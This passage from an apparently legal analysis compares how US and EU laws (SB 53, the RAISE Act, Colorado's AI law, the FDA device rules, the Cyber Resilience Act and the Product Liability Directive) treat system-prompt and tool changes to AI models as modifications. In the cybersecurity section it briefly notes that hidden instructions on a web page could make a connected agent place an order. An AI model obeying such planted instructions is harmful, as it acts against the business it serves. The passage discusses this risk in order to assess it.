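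Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must decide for themselves what the definition leaves open. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each must publish a safety framework that describes how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough" to require a report. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises developers to write a definition into their internal policies, and its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes.

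OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, contains no such criteria. It does list reasons to update a report on a model covered by the EU Act, including when the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". A new harness could qualify. OpenAI makes no similar commitment for California, although it treats a single test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, partly because better scaffolding may reveal greater capabilities. The June 2026 framework from xAI (2026) has a similar trigger for new evaluations and does not define "substantially modified" either.

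California may not settle the matter soon. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three of the act's definitions, but all three concern which models and developers the act covers.

A prompt edit could still break the act without substantially modifying the model, because large developers must comply with their own published frameworks and may not make materially false statements about doing so. xAI lists system prompts among its safeguards, as "high-priority instructions" that enforce its policy on refusals. If xAI deleted those instructions without changing its framework, a prosecutor could argue that it had broken its commitment. xAI could reply that it promises these safeguards only "as appropriate" and reserves the right to change its approach.

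A numerical commitment would be harder to avoid. The December 2025 version of xAI's framework allowed deployment only if Grok answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry (xAI, 2025). A harmful new prompt could push Grok over that limit as easily as retraining could. The June 2026 version contains no such figure.

Even if a new prompt did require a transparency report, readers might learn little about the prompt from it. The report covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Unlike the Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice, it doesn't have to include the system prompt. The act also defines catastrophe far too narrowly to cover an assistant that helps one poisoner. A catastrophe must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more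 than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model gave expert help with a chemical weapon.

### The bill that covered models combined with software

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with harnesses more directly. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *From Veto to Victory* (2025) traces the path from that bill to SB 53. A draft that LegiPlex summarises already distinguished "derivative" models from the models they came from. In the final bill, the derivatives of a covered model included unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software.

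On that wording, the chemical firm's agent would have been a derivative, and arguably so would its plain assistant. But the firm would not have become a developer. The company that trained the model would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill would therefore have covered harnesses without giving every business that built one a model developer's duties. This avoids the EU's problem of millions of businesses accidentally becoming model providers, but it makes the AI company answerable for products it may never have seen.

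California also has a law on training data, which applies to systems as well as models. According to the legislature's summary, reproduced by CalMatters, a developer must publish documentation on its training data before it releases a generative AI system or service, or a "substantial modification" to one. The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine-tuning. A prompt edit with a large effect fits this definition fairly well. The developer would then have to publish documentation on its training data even though the data had not changed.

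### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger as California's law. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

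New York could clear up the ambiguity more easily, though. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will carry out the act and may adopt rules for it. The office could, for instance, list which changes to tools or safety instructions require a new report.

The chemical firm's own position is more certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. This includes companies that reach the model through the provider's online interface. The firm therefore owes no transparency report, however differently its team of agents behaves from the bare model.

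### Colorado asks what the system is for

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Its replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers software that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education.

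The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, contains two definitions of a change. One of them, "intentional and substantial modification", means a deliberate change that materially alters the system's "intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted use". The 2024 act used the same term for a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, so Colorado now tests for a material change in use instead of a new risk.

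The EU Act's test of purpose depends mainly on the provider's documents. Colorado's law uses the word "configured", which matters for prompts because it means a company can change a system's use by setting it up differently, even if every document stays the same. A prompt template that makes a general assistant rank job applicants very probably changes its use in this way.

A company that turns the assistant into a recruiting tool and sells it becomes a developer and must give its customers documentation. The original assistant's maker generally does not share that duty if the two companies are unrelated. A company that builds the tool only for its own hiring is not a developer, but it still has a deployer's duties, such as telling applicants about the tool. The EU Act is stricter here because a company can become a provider even if it only uses the tool itself, as in the warehouse job example.

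The second definition covers smaller changes. A "material update" is an update, revision or new version that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's stated use, or its outputs or performance in a way relevant to that use. Updates include changes to "associated software, model parameters, default settings, or documentation". The text does not mention system prompts, but a vendor's built-in prompt very likely counts as associated software or a default setting. The list also includes model parameters, so Colorado treats changes to weights and to the surrounding software alike.

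If a vendor adds a line to its hiring tool's prompt that gives more credit for unbroken careers, and this materially changes the rankings, it must notify each employer that uses the tool within a reasonable time. It can put the details in public release notes if it also tells each employer directly about the notes. It must keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years. Cosmetic edits and bug fixes that don't materially influence the results are exempt. An update that materially changes the outputs is not exempt, even if it makes the rankings fairer.

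This law covers prompt changes more clearly than the other American laws here, but the duty is light. The vendor has to tell its customers but does not have to repeat a conformity assessment. The law would not cover the solvent assistant, which makes no decisions about jobs or loans. Colorado also exempts chatbots that only inform people or answer questions, provided nobody markets or configures them for such decisions and a usage policy forbids that use.

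### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The rules for federal purchases of language models cover several layers of a product. An executive order of July 2025 requires the models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to carry it out. The order lists the system prompt among the documents a supplier can disclose to be open about a model's ideological judgements, and it discourages demands for the weights.

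Under the guidance, agencies should likewise ask for enough information to assess risk management "at the model, system, and/or application level", as quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). ExecutiveGov reports that they may also ask about controls for organisations and about third-party modifications. An agency that asks about all of these does not need to decide whether a new prompt creates a new model.

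The information can go out of date as soon as the supplier edits its prompt, unless the contract also requires notice of later edits. Agencies must let staff report outputs that violate the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, and such reports can reveal a change whatever its cause. An agency that buys through a reseller may learn less, because it depends on the original developer's cooperation. The guidance, which expires on 11 December 2027, concerns bias and accuracy, so an assistant that had become more helpful to poisoners could still comply.

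A general federal law might have the same ambiguity as California's. Anthropic has proposed one under which developers would publish summaries of their tests and update them "if models are substantially modified", but its outline of the proposal does not define that phrase.

### Product rules look at risk and purpose

EU product law has dealt with altered products for much longer than AI law has. Schnurr sets out the test in the Commission's general guide to product rules, known as the Blue Guide. A modified product counts as a new one if three conditions hold:

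- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee
- the nature of the hazard has changed, or the risk has increased
- someone supplies the product or, where relevant, puts it into service

The guide has a parallel test for software, and it treats updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

The second condition makes the Blue Guide's test narrower than the AI Act's, which on a literal reading also covers improvements. Suppose one provider of a high-risk system adds warnings to its prompt and another provider of such a system removes warnings from its own. Both edits may affect compliance under the AI Act. Only the removal looks like a substantial modification under the Blue Guide, assuming the added warnings create no new hazard.

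The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, makes a similar test binding law and covers digital as well as physical changes. If a factory used a language model to direct a robot arm, changing the prompt so that the arm kept moving near people might require new protective measures. The edit could then be a substantial modification, even though the arm and the model's weights were unchanged.

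**Cybersecurity.** The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as apps and connected devices. Its definition of a substantial modification closely follows the AI Act's, but refers to essential cybersecurity requirements instead of the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as Schnurr describes it, the question is whether a software update brings risks the original assessment did not cover. Relevant factors include new ways for attackers to get in, new attack scenarios, and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks.

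If the chemical firm sold its assistant as an app, this test would separate two changes that the rules on GPAI models treat alike. The instructions for trained chemists create little cybersecurity risk, however dangerous the chemistry. Connecting the app to the ordering system creates more, because hidden instructions in a web page could then make the agent place an order. The firm could avoid a substantial modification by assessing that risk before the first release.

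Schnurr recommends the EU's guidance on changes to medical devices as a model for the AI Act. The guidance combines a flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant software changes. It covers older devices that manufacturers can still sell under certificates from the previous rules, a transitional treatment that a significant change can end. Similar guidance for the AI Act would spare providers much guesswork if its examples included prompt edits, although the same edit can have very different effects in two models.

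The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges changes to medical devices by risk and purpose. For many devices, the manufacturer needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. Since a 2022 amendment, manufacturers can instead ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan". In a plan for software that uses AI, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

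The plan serves much the same purpose as the AI Act's exception for changes foreseen in the initial assessment, but the FDA reviews it in advance. A manufacturer could plausibly include a set of tested prompt templates and the accuracy each must reach. The manufacturer would struggle to get approval for a plan to rewrite the prompt in whatever way seems useful, because the FDA expects the plan to describe specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

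**Liability for harm.** The rules described so far require someone to test, report or apply for approval. The EU's new Product Liability Directive instead determines who pays after a defective product injures someone. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, including software, even when it runs in the cloud.

The directive takes its threshold for a substantial modification from the relevant safety rules. Where those rules don't set one, it uses a test like the Blue Guide's. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in an unforeseen way, and this creates a hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or raises the risk. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as a manufacturer. According to a recital, a software update or an AI system's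 continued learning can be a substantial modification.

The chemical firm would probably be the manufacturer of its assistant from the start, because it built the product and sells it under its own name. It normally could not avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose only when it changed the prompt, since software updates are within its control. An injured person would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, and a court might decide that an assistant for trained chemists need not refuse every request that a public assistant should. But neither side would have to establish whether the firm had modified the model.

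The likely answers for a new system prompt are below. "Inferred" means that the law does not mention prompts, so the answer is based on its general wording.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Does a new prompt count? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" frontier model | Company that trained the model | Unclear; probably not for ordinary edits | Inferred; term undefined |
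| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | The same | Inferred; exemption for companies that only build on models is explicit |
| California training-data law | Update that materially changes functionality or performance | Developer of the system or service | Yes, if the effect is material | Inferred |
| Colorado: material update | Update likely to materially affect relevant outputs, performance or stated use | Developer of the decision tool | Yes, if it materially affects decisions | Inferred from "associated software" and "default settings" |
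| Colorado: intentional and substantial modification | Deliberate change that materially alters use | Whoever makes the change, unless only for internal use | Yes, if it gives the system a new use | Inferred from "configured" |
| US federal procurement | An agency buys a language model | Supplier | No test for modifications; the supplier can disclose the prompt | Disclosure explicit in the 2025 order |
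| FDA device rules | Possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or major change in intended use | Device manufacturer | Yes, if it has that effect and no authorised plan covers it | Inferred |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Change that affects cybersecurity compliance or intended purpose | Manufacturer, or whoever modifies and supplies the product | Rarely; new tools are more likely to count | Inferred |
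| EU Product Liability Directive | Unforeseen change that creates or raises a risk, where safety rules set no other threshold | Manufacturer, or whoever modifies and supplies the product | Yes, if it makes the product more dangerous in an unforeseen way | Inferred; software updates are explicit |
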